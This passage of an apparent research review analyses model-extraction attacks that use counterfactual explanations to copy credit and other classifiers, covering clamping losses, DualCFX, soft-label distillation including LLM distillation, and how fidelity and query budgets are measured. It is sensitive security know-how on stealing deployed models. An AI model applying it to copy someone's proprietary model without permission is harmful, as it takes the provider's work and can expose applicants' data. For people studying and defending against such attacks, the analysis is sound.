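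Tests with parts of the method removed help show what the sharing contributes. On Adult, with a neural network target, fidelity was 90.8% for the full method and 81.6% without counterfactuals. Replacing the calculated weights with a fixed weight of one third lowered fidelity only to 88.7%, so most of the gain came from sharing the counterfactuals rather than from calculating the weights. A version that used the average of each class as its prototype and counted the counterfactuals as ordinary approvals reached 82.4%, less than one point above the version without counterfactuals.

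*Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* presented an earlier version of the method, which used a fixed weight and added a penalty when the counterfactuals were closer to one prototype than to the other. If each cloud is a single point, making these distances equal puts the surrogate's boundary exactly through the counterfactual. This is a good approximation when the counterfactual is close to the target's boundary, but it causes an error when the generator places the counterfactual well past that boundary. Zhao and colleagues stress that many generators overshoot. RECAST does not use this penalty.

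With 300 queries, the earlier version reached 93 to 94% fidelity on four datasets, compared with 85 to 88% for surrogates that treated counterfactuals as ordinary approvals. All the target models were logistic regressions, whose flat decision boundaries suit a surrogate that can only represent a flat boundary.

Zhao and colleagues considered weighting individual training rows differently, a more familiar remedy, but decided against it for RECAST. Weighting usually corrects a skewed sample on the assumption that the data can identify one right answer. With a fixed collection and one-sided counterfactuals, many boundaries fit the same rows, and weighting the rows does not show which one is the target's.

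## Correcting the training loss: clamped counterfactuals and soft labels

An attacker can also keep the training set unchanged and modify the loss for counterfactuals. Dissanayake and Dutta designed such a loss for one-sided counterfactuals, where DualCF does not work. Their method, the Counterfactual Clamping Attack, needs no extra calls to the provider. Ordinary training pushes the surrogate's predicted probability for a counterfactual towards 1, but clamping only requires it to be at least about 0.5.

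### The clamping loss

The attacker gives refused queries the label 0, accepted queries the label 1 and counterfactuals the label 0.5. For a surrogate probability $p$ and any label $y$ between 0 and 1, the cross-entropy is

$$L(p,y)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The clamping loss for one row is then

$$L_k(p,y)=\begin{cases}L(p,y) & \text{if } y=0 \text{ or } y=1,\\[2pt] L(p,k)-h(k) & \text{if } y=0.5 \text{ and } p\le k,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } y=0.5 \text{ and } p>k.\end{cases}$$

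The first line keeps the ordinary loss for queries. The second applies to a counterfactual that the surrogate scores at or below $k$, and it grows as the score falls. Subtracting the constant $h(k)=L(k,k)$, the lowest value that $L(p,k)$ can take, makes the loss zero at $p=k$. The third line sets the loss to zero for any counterfactual that scores above $k$.

Dissanayake and Dutta normally set $k$ to 0.5, which makes $h(k)=\log 2\approx 0.693$. If the surrogate gives a counterfactual a probability of 0.3, then $L(0.3,\,0.5)\approx 0.780$, and subtracting $h(k)$ leaves a loss of about 0.087. With an ordinary label of 1, the loss would be 1.204.

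| Surrogate's probability for the counterfactual | Ordinary label of 1 | Clamped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.511 |
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 |

Clamping also pushes the surrogate's score $z$ up less strongly than an ordinary label of 1 does. The ordinary label pushes with a strength of $1-p$, which is still 0.5 when the counterfactual is on the surrogate's boundary. Clamping pushes with a strength of $0.5-p$, which falls to zero at the boundary.

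Setting $k=1$ reduces the clamping loss to the ordinary loss. Dissanayake and Dutta trained their baseline surrogates this way, so the two kinds of surrogate in their main comparison saw the same sort of data and differed only in the loss. Clamping requires the attacker to know which rows are counterfactuals, so an attacker cannot apply it to a pooled file of labelled records without that information.

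### Where the clamped boundary ends up

In the running example, the refused query $(0,0)$ is 2.0 short of the target's boundary and its counterfactual is 0.44 past it. Suppose the attacker also has one accepted query on the same perpendicular to the boundary, and trains a linear surrogate without a weight penalty until it is close to its limit.

Under clamping, the surrogate's boundary no longer has to keep its distance from the counterfactual. It settles midway between the refused and the accepted query, unless that would leave the counterfactual on the refused side. In that case it stops at the counterfactual. The table gives the boundary's displacement from the target's, with negative numbers meaning towards the refused applicants:

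| Accepted query's distance past the boundary | Counterfactual labelled 1 | Counterfactual labelled 0.5 | Clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.78 | +0.44 | −0.75 |
| 2.0 | −0.78 | +0.44 | 0 |
| 4.0 | −0.78 | +0.44 | +0.44 |

A clamped counterfactual therefore limits the surrogate's error in only one direction. It keeps the surrogate from refusing people well inside the approved region, but it doesn't keep the surrogate from approving too many people when the accepted queries lie much closer to the boundary than the refused ones, as in the first row. With many queries on both sides, this difference in distance should be small along most of the boundary.

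The histograms for HELOC suggest that the surrogates' decision boundaries end up close to the counterfactuals. The clamped surrogate's probabilities formed two clusters on the approved side, one near 1 and one near 0.5. Dissanayake and Dutta attribute the cluster near 0.5 to the counterfactuals.

### Labelling counterfactuals 0.5

A simpler method is to keep the label of 0.5 and train with plain cross-entropy. Dissanayake and Dutta tried this with two surrogate designs, averaging the results over 20 runs, and it produced worse copies than clamping.

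The plain loss is symmetric around 0.5, so it penalises a counterfactual with a score of 0.7 as much as one with a score of 0.3. In the running example, a perfect copy of the target would give the counterfactual its true probability of 0.9 and incur a penalty of 0.511. Training lowers this penalty by moving the boundary to the counterfactual, 0.44 too far into the approved region. Dissanayake and Dutta give essentially this explanation for the poorer results.

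Overshoot may not be the whole explanation. If every counterfactual lay exactly on the target's boundary, a label of 0.5 would be correct, and the middle column of the table would contain only zeros. The usual generator mostly returned points with probabilities close to 0.5, so the overshoot should have been small. The plain loss may also contribute because it trains the surrogate's boundary to pass through every counterfactual. When the counterfactuals overshoot by slightly different amounts, a flexible network must bend its boundary to reach them all. Clamping only requires the boundary to stay on one side of them.

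### The Lipschitz argument

Dissanayake and Dutta derived the method from a bound on how far two models' outputs can differ. A model is Lipschitz with constant $\gamma$ if its output probability changes by at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance between inputs. Their result uses local Lipschitz continuity, which requires this only within a neighbourhood of each point.

Suppose the target $m$ and the surrogate $s$ give the same probability at every counterfactual, and every point on the target's boundary has a counterfactual within a distance $\delta$. Take a boundary point $x$ and a counterfactual $w$ that close to it. Because $m(w)=s(w)$,

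$$|s(x)-m(x)|=\big|\,[s(x)-s(w)]-[m(x)-m(w)]\,\big|\le(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\,\delta,$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the two models' constants. Each bracket is the change in one model's output over a distance of at most $\delta$. Since $m(x)=0.5$, the surrogate's probability all along the target's boundary is within $(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\delta$ of 0.5.

A logistic model is steepest at its boundary, where its slope is a quarter of the length of its weight vector, or 5/4 = 1.25 in the running example. If the surrogate is equally steep and every boundary point has a counterfactual within 0.04, the surrogate's probability at those points must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the nearest counterfactual can be 0.2 away, the bound only places the probability within 0.5 of 0.5, which is true of any probability.

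For networks with ReLU activations, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cubes with sides of length $\epsilon$. Two points in the same cube are at most $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ apart, where $d$ is the number of features. If every cube that the boundary crosses contains a counterfactual, the bound becomes $\sqrt{d}(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\epsilon$.

The bound motivates the loss but does not guarantee that it works. It assumes that the two models agree exactly at the counterfactuals, whereas clamping only pushes the surrogate's output to at least 0.5. If the target gives a counterfactual 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.5, they differ by 0.4 there. The bound also limits the difference between the models' probabilities, not the distance between their decision boundaries. A surrogate that gives 0.45 at a point on the target's boundary may have its own boundary very close by or far away,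 depending on how steeply its probability rises.

### Are steeper targets harder to copy?

If the bound describes what happens in practice, targets with larger Lipschitz constants should be harder to copy. Dissanayake and Dutta tested this by training targets with different penalties on their weights while keeping the surrogate's design and penalty fixed. They estimated each target's constant by multiplying its layers' spectral norms (the most each layer's weights can stretch an input). For a given number of queries, fidelity tended to be lower for targets with larger constants.

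This agrees with the bound, but steepness may not be the cause. Scaling up a logistic model's weights raises its Lipschitz constant but changes neither its labels nor its closest counterfactuals at a threshold of 0.5, so the attacker's training data would stay the same. In a network, a weaker penalty also lets the boundary bend more, which makes it harder for any method to learn. The experiment changed the steepness and the boundary's shape together. Rescaling only the last layer of a trained target, including its constant term, would test the effect of steepness alone.

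### Fidelity with 400 queries

The main experiment compared clamping with ordinary training on four datasets, with 400 queries and one-sided counterfactuals. The target had two hidden layers. One surrogate had the same design, and the other had a third hidden layer. The table gives average fidelity in per cent over 100 runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Dataset and surrogate | Real records: ordinary | Real records: clamped | Uniform points: ordinary | Uniform points: clamped |
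|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, same design | 91 ± 3.2 | 94 ± 3.2 | 84 ± 3.2 | 91 ± 3.2 |
| Adult, extra layer | 91 ± 4.5 | 94 ± 3.2 | 84 ± 3.2 | 90 ± 3.2 |
| COMPAS, same design | 92 ± 3.2 | 96 ± 2.0 | 94 ± 1.7 | 96 ± 2.0 |
| COMPAS, extra layer | 91 ± 8.9 | 96 ± 3.2 | 94 ± 2.0 | 94 ± 8.9 |
| Default Credit, same design | 89 ± 8.9 | 99 ± 0.9 | 95 ± 2.2 | 96 ± 1.4 |
| Default Credit, extra layer | 90 ± 7.7 | 97 ± 4.5 | 95 ± 2.2 | 95 ± 11.8 |
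| HELOC, same design | 91 ± 4.7 | 96 ± 2.2 | 92 ± 2.8 | 94 ± 2.4 |
| HELOC, extra layer | 90 ± 7.4 | 95 ± 5.5 | 91 ± 3.3 | 93 ± 3.2 |

On real records, clamping raised average fidelity by three to ten points in every row. Over 100 runs, a standard deviation of 3.2 points gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, so even the smallest of these gains is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gain was on Default Credit with a surrogate of the same design as the target, where average fidelity rose from 89% to 99%. The spread there fell from 8.9 points to 0.9, so an attacker making a single attempt would be unlikely to get a poor copy.

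The results on uniform points are less consistent. On Adult, clamping raised fidelity from 84% to 91%. But with the extra layer, average fidelity on COMPAS and Default Credit did not improve, and the standard deviations became four or five times as large. Fidelity cannot exceed 100%, so a standard deviation of 11.8 around an average of 95% means that some of the clamped surrogates were very bad copies away from the real data.

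Dissanayake and Dutta also used neural-network surrogates to copy a random forest with 100 trees and a linear regression classifier, both trained on Adult. Clamping did at least as well as ordinary training for both targets over 20 runs. The Lipschitz argument does not cover the forest, because the forest's output jumps at each split.

### Where clamping does worse

A further set of experiments combined three target designs with three surrogate designs, using 100 or 200 queries on Adult, COMPAS and HELOC. Counting real records and uniform points separately gives 108 comparisons. Average fidelity was higher with clamping in 78 of them, equal in 17 and lower in 13.

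Of the 13 comparisons that clamping lost, 12 were on uniform points, and 12 involved surrogates with three or four hidden layers. The worst loss was on COMPAS, with a target of three hidden layers and a surrogate of four. With 100 queries, ordinary training reached 94% fidelity on uniform points and clamping reached 85%. With 200 queries, they reached 94% and 90%. But on real records, clamping raised fidelity for the same pair of networks from 84% to 91% with 100 queries. The better training loss for an attacker can therefore depend on whether they care about typical applicants or unusual inputs. Clamping also lost some comparisons when the generator aimed for robust or realistic counterfactuals.

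One plausible reason is that clamping constrains the surrogate less. An ordinary label of 1 pushes the area around each counterfactual firmly into the approved class, while clamping allows the counterfactual to sit on the surrogate's boundary. A deep network trained on 100 queries can then bend its boundary more freely where it has no data.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar criticism in their work on Wasserstein prototypes, arguing that clamping risks overfitting when queries are few. They report that the fidelity of surrogates trained with clamping fell noticeably as the surrogates became more complex. But their main comparison is hard to interpret, because their figures for ordinary training with 500 queries on logistic regression targets are identical, including the spreads, to those Dissanayake and Dutta reported for 400 queries on neural networks. The pattern in Dissanayake and Dutta's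 results is better evidence for the criticism.

### Soft labels

In clamping, the label 0.5 only marks a point as a counterfactual, and the attacker does not know what probability the target model assigns to that point. If the provider returns probabilities, the attacker can train on those instead. Researchers call them soft labels, in contrast to hard labels of 0 or 1.

The attacker trains the surrogate with the cross-entropy $L(p,q)$, where $q$ is the target's probability for a point and $p$ is the surrogate's. For a given $q$, this loss is lowest when $p = q$, so a perfect copy of the target has the lowest possible loss on every point, wherever the points lie. Moving a correct boundary towards the midpoint between query and counterfactual therefore cannot reduce the loss, as it can with hard labels.

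The two points are enough to recover the boundary. The target's probabilities for the query and the counterfactual correspond to scores of −10 and 2.2. The points are 2.44 apart, so the score rises by 5 per unit of distance and reaches zero 2.0 from the query, where the target's boundary is.

For a linear target, though, an attacker with exact probabilities hardly needs counterfactuals, because Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving attack works with $d+1$ ordinary queries. Counterfactuals may still help if the provider rounds its answers. The target gives $(0,0)$ a probability of 0.00005, which rounds to 0.00 at two decimal places and no longer shows how far away the boundary is. The counterfactual's probability is still 0.90 after rounding. For neural networks, probabilities at distant points do not show where the boundary bends, so points near it remain useful.

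### Extraction by distillation

Knowledge distillation means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. Companies usually use it for compression, training a small "student" model to replace their own large "teacher". Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) used it for extraction in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*.

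Their attacker knew nothing about the training data and drew every feature at random between −3 and 3. The target had 16 hidden layers and the surrogate three. A generative network produced the counterfactuals, and the provider returned the target's output along with each one. The attacker trained the surrogate on the counterfactuals with a loss that combined ordinary classification with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

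$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,M\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,M\big),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P/M)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

The experiments measured the effects of distillation and counterfactuals separately. On Give Me Some Credit, ordinary training reached 55 to 75% fidelity on the random queries, depending on the number of queries, and 80 to 85% on counterfactuals. Distillation on counterfactuals reached 82% with 50 queries and 85% with 100. Ordinary training on counterfactuals needed 300 and 500 queries to reach the same levels. On a credit card fraud dataset, distillation reached 90% with 100 queries, while ordinary training needed 1,000.

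At the same number of queries, the gains from distillation were smaller, at 2 to 6 points of fidelity with counterfactuals and 3 to 6 without. Counterfactuals added 4 to 27 points to a distilled surrogate. The savings in queries look large because the fidelity curves had nearly flattened, so gaining even a few points took many more queries.

Several features of the design make these gains hard to attribute. Ezzeddine and colleagues tried a range of weights for the distillation loss and reported the best result, which probably overstates the benefit of distillation slightly. The counterfactuals came from a generator that had learned to produce realistic records, and they replaced queries that looked nothing like real borrowers, so some of the benefit may come from realism rather than closeness to the boundary. The absolute figures also depend on the mix of classes. In the original Give Me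 Some Credit data, about 93% of borrowers are "good", so without rebalancing, a surrogate that approved everyone could have scored higher than any of the surrogates reported here.

Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025) reused the attack in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, with a temperature between 1 and 10. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities makes small differences between confident answers easier to learn. At a temperature of 5, the probability for the running example's query rises from 0.00005 to 0.12. Going from 50 to 1,000 queries raised fidelity from 70% to 80% on California house prices and from 68% to 96% on brain recordings that show whether a person's eyes are open. They did not compare soft labels with hard labels, so these results do not show what the soft labels or the temperature contributed.

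### Distilling language models with counterfactuals

*Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake et al., 2025) provides the clearest test of how soft labels and counterfactuals interact. It distills large language models into smaller ones for text classification, using between 8 and 512 training examples. Its method, CoD, replaces half of the examples with counterfactuals of the other half. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual by changing a sentence as little as possible, for example from "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie". CoD keeps the new sentence only if it changes the large model's label. As in DualCF, each example and its counterfactual go into the same training batch.

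With eight examples, CoD raised the small model's accuracy from 67.1% to 75.8% on Amazon reviews and from 71.4% to 83.5% on IMDB reviews. These figures measure task accuracy, not fidelity to the large model. By 512 examples, the advantage had mostly disappeared or turned into a small loss. CoD also lowered accuracy in some tests with few examples. With eight examples, it reduced accuracy on tweets from 58.6% to 55.6% when the teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 0.5 billion.

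Hamman and colleagues then removed the soft labels on SST2, a set of short extracts from film reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training examples | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 55.3 | 62.2 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| Hard labels, with counterfactuals | 61.3 | 65.1 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Soft labels | 61.7 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 89.9 |
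| Soft labels, with counterfactuals | 71.9 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 89.2 |

With eight examples, counterfactuals added 10.2 points when the small model also had soft labels and 6.0 when it did not. With 32 examples, they added 6.4 and 0.4. These results are consistent with hard labels causing a boundary shift that cancels part of the benefit. The evidence is limited to one dataset and five runs, and at eight examples the results varied by four to six points between runs. With 16 or more examples, soft labels added more than counterfactuals did.

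Although CoD is applied to compression, it could also be used for extraction, because it needs the large model only to label or score the rewritten sentences. An attacker could use GPT-4o to write counterfactuals for someone else's text classifier and check them with ordinary queries, even if the provider offered no explanations.

### Two theorems about counterfactuals in distillation

Hamman and colleagues support the method with a theorem about logistic regression. The Fisher information, which measures how much information an observation provides about a model's weights, is proportional to $q(1-q)$ for a point with probability $q$. This product is highest on the boundary, where it equals 0.25. In the running example, it is 0.09 for the counterfactual and 0.000045 for the query, about 2,000 times smaller. They conclude that a surrogate trained partly on counterfactuals should recover the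 weights more accurately.

The theorem assumes that labels are random draws from the target's probabilities, so a point with a probability of 0.9 would get the label 0 one time in ten. A deployed classifier gives such a point the label 1 every time. The theorem leaves out this consistency, which causes the boundary shift under hard labels.

Another assumption is that counterfactuals and ordinary examples are spread out in about the same way. This cannot hold in every direction, because points on the boundary all have a score of zero, while the scores of ordinary examples vary widely. Counterfactuals reveal where the boundary is but little about how steeply the probability rises across it. An attacker who only wants to match the target model's labels doesn't need to know the steepness.

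The other theorem covers nonlinear models and bounds the Hausdorff distance between the two boundaries, which is the greatest distance from any point on either boundary to the other. Suppose each example is within $\alpha$ of its counterfactual and the models agree on both points. Each model's boundary then crosses the segment between them, so the two crossings are at most $\alpha$ apart. If every point on either boundary is within $\varepsilon$ of such a crossing, the Hausdorff distance is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$.

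The proof uses only the labels of the two points, so it also applies to surrogates trained on hard labels. But the bound does not rule out the boundary shift. In the running example, $\alpha$ is 2.44, and a shift of 0.78 is well within the bound. The bound becomes useful when the original examples are close to the boundary.

Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, apply the same bound to question answering, where the large model answers questions from a passage of text. GPT-4o-mini edits the passage so that it supports a different answer, for instance by swapping one person's name for another. Kehelella and Dutta found that training only on examples near the large model's boundary, which the bound suggests choosing, made the small model worse. Adding the edited passages helped. On TriviaQA, 32 pairs raised the exact-match rate by an average of 8.77 percentage points over ordinary distillation.

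## How the corrections compare, and how copies are measured

DualCFX corrects the boundary shift by adding second-order counterfactuals to the training set, and clamping corrects it by changing the loss. Dissanayake and Dutta compared the two methods on the Default Credit and HELOC datasets.

They tested four methods from the same starting queries. Ordinary training used the queries and their two-sided counterfactuals, and DualCFX added the second-order counterfactuals. One version of clamping had only one-sided counterfactuals, while the other had all the data that DualCFX had. Each cell gives average fidelity in per cent, on real records and then on uniform points:

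| Dataset, surrogate and starting queries | Ordinary, two-sided | DualCFX | Clamped, one-sided | Clamped, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Credit, same design, 100 | 95 / 90 | 99 / 95 | 94 / 92 | 99 / 97 |
| Default Credit, same design, 200 | 96 / 90 | 99 / 96 | 98 / 95 | 99 / 98 |
| Default Credit, extra layer, 100 | 92 / 88 | 98 / 92 | 93 / 89 | 98 / 93 |
| Default Credit, extra layer, 200 | 96 / 89 | 99 / 94 | 96 / 94 | 99 / 96 |
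| HELOC, same design, 100 | 94 / 91 | 97 / 98 | 90 / 84 | 98 / 98 |
| HELOC, same design, 200 | 96 / 93 | 98 / 98 | 92 / 89 | 98 / 99 |
| HELOC, extra layer, 100 | 92 / 88 | 91 / 92 | 90 / 84 | 96 / 96 |
| HELOC, extra layer, 200 | 95 / 93 | 92 / 94 | 91 / 88 | 97 / 97 |

Two-sided clamping beat DualCFX in ten of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other six. Both methods used the same training data and differed only in the loss, so this is the cleanest result in the table. The lead was at most two points except on HELOC with the extra layer, where it was three to five.

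With that extra layer, DualCFX also fell below ordinary training on real HELOC records. The second-order counterfactuals probably didn't cause this, since the clamped surrogate reached 96 and 97% with the same data. The ordinary loss pushes the surrogate to give confident, opposite answers to two nearby points, and a deeper network may distort its boundary elsewhere to do so.

One-sided clamping did worse than two-sided ordinary training in all eight HELOC comparisons, by two to seven points. On Default Credit, it did better in six of eight. So an attacker with two-sided counterfactuals and ordinary training may do better than one with only one-sided counterfactuals and a better loss. But the table has no ordinary surrogate trained on one-sided counterfactuals, so it does not show the effect of clamping in the one-sided case.

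The one-sided HELOC figures are also oddly low. In another of Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments, apparently with the same networks and again with 100 queries, one-sided clamping reached 94% on real records and 92% on uniform points, compared with 90% and 84% here. Those higher figures would have roughly matched two-sided ordinary training. Dissanayake and Dutta warn that exact results vary with the data split, the initial weights and the randomness of the generator, but the eight-point difference on uniform points is large for two averages.

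The comparison table gives no standard deviations. If single runs varied by about five points, as they did on HELOC with 400 queries, an average over 50 runs would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. One-point differences in the table could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Counting calls

The four methods make different numbers of calls for the same starting queries. Suppose an attacker has 100 starting queries, half of which the target refuses, and each call submits one input and returns its label and any counterfactual the provider offers:

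| Method | Calls | Training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped, one-sided | 100 | 150 |
| Ordinary, two-sided | 100 | 200 |
| DualCFX | 200 | 300 |
| Clamped, two-sided | 200 | 300 |

With 100 starting queries, DualCFX leads ordinary training by an average of 4.0 points over the two datasets, two surrogates and two reference sets, and two-sided clamping leads it by 5.6. To compare all three at 200 calls, ordinary training needs 200 starting queries, while the other two keep their 100. The leads then shrink to 1.8 points for DualCFX and 3.4 for two-sided clamping. Two-sided clamping still beats ordinary training in all eight comparisons, even though it has 300 training rows and ordinary training has 400. DualCFX does better in six and loses the two HELOC comparisons that use the surrogate with the extra layer.

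The plots in *DualCF* also count starting queries, so a point plotted at 50 queries stands for 100 calls by DualCF and 50 by the competing methods. Khouna and colleagues counted every request to the target, but they set large budgets of 50 queries per node in the target tree, or 5,050 queries for a tree with 101 nodes. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well an attacker limited to 100 queries would do.

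A provider might instead charge separately for labels and counterfactuals. The cost would then match the number of training rows, because the attacker already knows which side of the boundary each counterfactual is on. Under this pricing, one-sided clamping with 200 starting queries costs as much as DualCFX with 100. At that equal cost, one-sided clamping does better than DualCFX in one of the eight comparisons, ties in two and does worse in five.

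Oksuz and colleagues argue that "one query" is not a consistent unit across studies. A label from the HELOC model is a yes-or-no answer, while a counterfactual adds ten numbers. Some explanation methods also evaluate the target many times for a single request. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the number of requests, the size and precision of each answer, the number of alternatives returned and, where possible, the number of evaluations inside the service. They also recommend plotting fidelity against queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity.

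### Real records and uniform points

The reference set can change which method scores higher. On HELOC with the extra layer and 200 starting queries, DualCFX scores three points lower than ordinary training on real records and one point higher on uniform points. In the COMPAS experiment with deeper networks, clamping helps on real records and hurts on uniform points.

The two reference sets cover very different inputs. Dissanayake and Dutta scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1 and drew points uniformly from the resulting cube. If real HELOC applicants had values in the lower half of each of the ten features, only one uniform point in 1,024 would fall in their region. A score on uniform points would then almost entirely measure the surrogate's performance on inputs outside the range of real applicants.

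That score still matters for some purposes. An applicant who wants to predict a lender's decision needs fidelity on people like themselves, but someone who claims to have recovered the whole function needs it everywhere. Oksuz and colleagues prefer to test such claims on uniform points, because real test records may never reach some branches of a decision tree. Khouna and colleagues, however, found the same fidelity trends on 3,000 uniform points as on test records.

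Fidelity measured on real records can also be misleading if the mix of classes is unrealistic. Dissanayake and Dutta cut the Adult and Default Credit data to equal numbers of each class, whereas only 24% of people in their original Adult data earned more than $50,000. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the target on 10% of the people the target refuses and 2% of those it approves, which is the kind of error that one-sided counterfactuals tend to cause. Its fidelity is 94% on a balanced reference set but about 92% in a population where the target refuses 76% of people.

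Class balance also affects fidelity measured on uniformly sampled points, so fidelity on either set is easier to judge next to the score of a model that always predicts the same class.

Both reference sets also contain many easy cases far from the boundary. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, discuss transferability, a measure that focuses on the boundary. The attacker makes small changes to inputs until the surrogate's prediction changes, then checks how many of the altered inputs also change the target's prediction.

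In the running example, the refused applicant $(0,0)$ is 2.0 from the target's boundary but only 1.22 from the boundary of the surrogate trained on that query and its counterfactual. Moving the applicant 1.3 straight towards the boundary changes the surrogate's decision but not the target's, while moving it 2.1 changes both. Transferability would reveal the boundary shift only with the smaller change, so the score depends heavily on how large a change the tester allows. Oliynyk and colleagues found limits on the size of the change from 0.01 to 0.9 in 12 papers, and conclude that the published scores are not comparable.

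### Imbalanced queries and other kinds of target

The head-to-head comparison used queries from class-balanced data. In a separate test on HELOC, Dissanayake and Dutta drew 80% of the queries from one class and 20% from the other, then reversed the proportions, keeping the target's training data and the test records the same. They reported the results as curves and did not state a conclusion about the effect of the imbalance.

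The design would make such a conclusion hard to draw. With one-sided counterfactuals, every query produces exactly one approved row, either the query itself or its counterfactual. If the target's decisions follow the classes, 200 mostly refused queries give 160 refused rows and 200 approved rows, 160 of them counterfactuals. When most queries are approved, they give 40 refused rows and 200 approved rows, 40 of them counterfactuals. The two cases differ in how much the attacker learns about the boundary as well as in class balance. A test that held the number of counterfactuals fixed would separate these effects.

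The imbalanced test in *DualCF* used two-sided counterfactuals, so every query returned a counterfactual whatever its label. DualCF's steadier results may therefore not extend to one-sided explanations.

When the target is not a neural network, the attacker must also choose what kind of surrogate to train. Clamping still worked when Dissanayake and Dutta used neural networks to copy a random forest and a linear regression classifier. They also trained a baseline surrogate of the same kind as the target. Khouna and colleagues found that trees and forests were easier to copy with a surrogate of the same kind, both for DualCF and for ordinary training on counterfactuals. Knowing settings such as the maximum depth gave no further advantage.

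Clamping needs a surrogate that can learn from a custom loss, which standard decision tree software does not support. An attacker copying a tree may therefore have to choose between the better loss and the better-matched model. Khouna and colleagues did not test clamping, so their results do not show which choice is better.

### Comparing attackers who know the same things

Oliynyk and colleagues based their guidelines on 47 papers about copying image classifiers. Their main rule is to compare attacks only if the attackers have the same knowledge. That knowledge includes the attacker's data, the outputs the target returns, the target's architecture and any pre-trained models the attacker can start from. They sorted the papers by the first three, which gave 24 possible combinations. No combination had more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none.

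Under this rule, DualCFX can be compared with two-sided clamping but not with one-sided clamping, which works with less information. Dissanayake and Dutta make the same point about their own table. The guidelines distinguish labels, probabilities and gradient-based explanations, but have no category for counterfactuals. A study of counterfactuals would also need to state whether they are one-sided or two-sided, and whether the provider accepts them as new queries.

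In both *DualCF* and Dissanayake and Dutta's paper, the attacker's queries came from the same dataset as the target's training records, which is the most favourable case for an attacker who doesn't have the training records themselves. The attacker in *DualCF* also scaled the features using averages from a quarter of the whole dataset, no matter how few of those records they sent as queries. An attacker with only 20 records would have to estimate the scales from those 20.

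Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that the query budget include any validation records labeled by the target. This affects attacks that train several surrogates and keep the best. In their study of LIME and SHAP, Magara and colleagues found that the original attack had chosen its best surrogate using the same records on which it reported fidelity, and they reported the average instead. Aïvodji and colleagues' attacker, who did not know the architecture, similarly kept the best of five networks. The labels needed for that choice would count as queries, and the reported fidelity is probably slightly too high.

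Query budgets should also be realistic. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which many deployed models allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or fewer than 1,000, and a monitoring method that can cut off a suspicious client after about 100. With 100 calls, DualCFX has only 50 starting queries. The head-to-head table starts at 200 calls for DualCFX and two-sided clamping, so it does not show how they perform under a 100-call limit.

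The HELOC target in the main experiments, a network with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, has 441 weights and constants, so an attack with 200 calls makes almost one call for every two parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues mention queries per parameter as a possible measure of efficiency and warn that success against simple models may not carry over to complex ones. Most of their recommendations apply to any kind of data, but their typical query numbers come from image models and are a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a small credit model needs.

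### Separating the sources of a gain

A fair comparison of two attacks that both use counterfactuals still does not show what the counterfactuals contribute. Oksuz and colleagues express their rule for a fair baseline, the same attacker without the explanation, as a formula for the explanation's contribution:

$$\Delta=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q).$$

Here $M$ is a measure such as fidelity, $A$ is the attack, $o$ is the target's prediction, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is the attacker's background knowledge and $Q$ is the query budget. All four methods compared in the table use counterfactuals, so it has no value for the second term.

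In *CUTPURSE*, Magara and colleagues tested the parts of LIME and SHAP explanations separately in the Autolycus attack, which repeatedly changes a few features of a known record and queries the target model with the result. Across 30 combinations of dataset and target, choosing features by SHAP's ranking instead of at random changed average fidelity by −0.16 points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35). LIME's cut-off values added 6.66 points.

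In the 12 combinations where cut-offs had clearly helped, the service's version was 0.71 points worse on average than one the attacker computed from its own records. The service's version had a large advantage, 5.41 points, only when the attacker's records covered a small share of the classes, such as six of 17 crops.

Counterfactuals need a similar test. An experimenter could replace each counterfactual with another labelled record to measure the value of an extra row, or with a record from the opposite class to measure the value of balanced classes. Replacing it with a boundary point, found by repeatedly halving the gap between an accepted and a refused record, would measure what the counterfactual adds beyond its closeness to the boundary.

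The result for LIME and SHAP cannot be used to predict the outcome of this test, because LIME's default cut-offs do not depend on the target, whereas counterfactuals do. Magara and colleagues also did not test neural networks, and their attacker saw probabilities and knew the target's model family. Their explanation-free attack was unsuited to purely categorical data, where it did 2.5 points worse than Autolycus.

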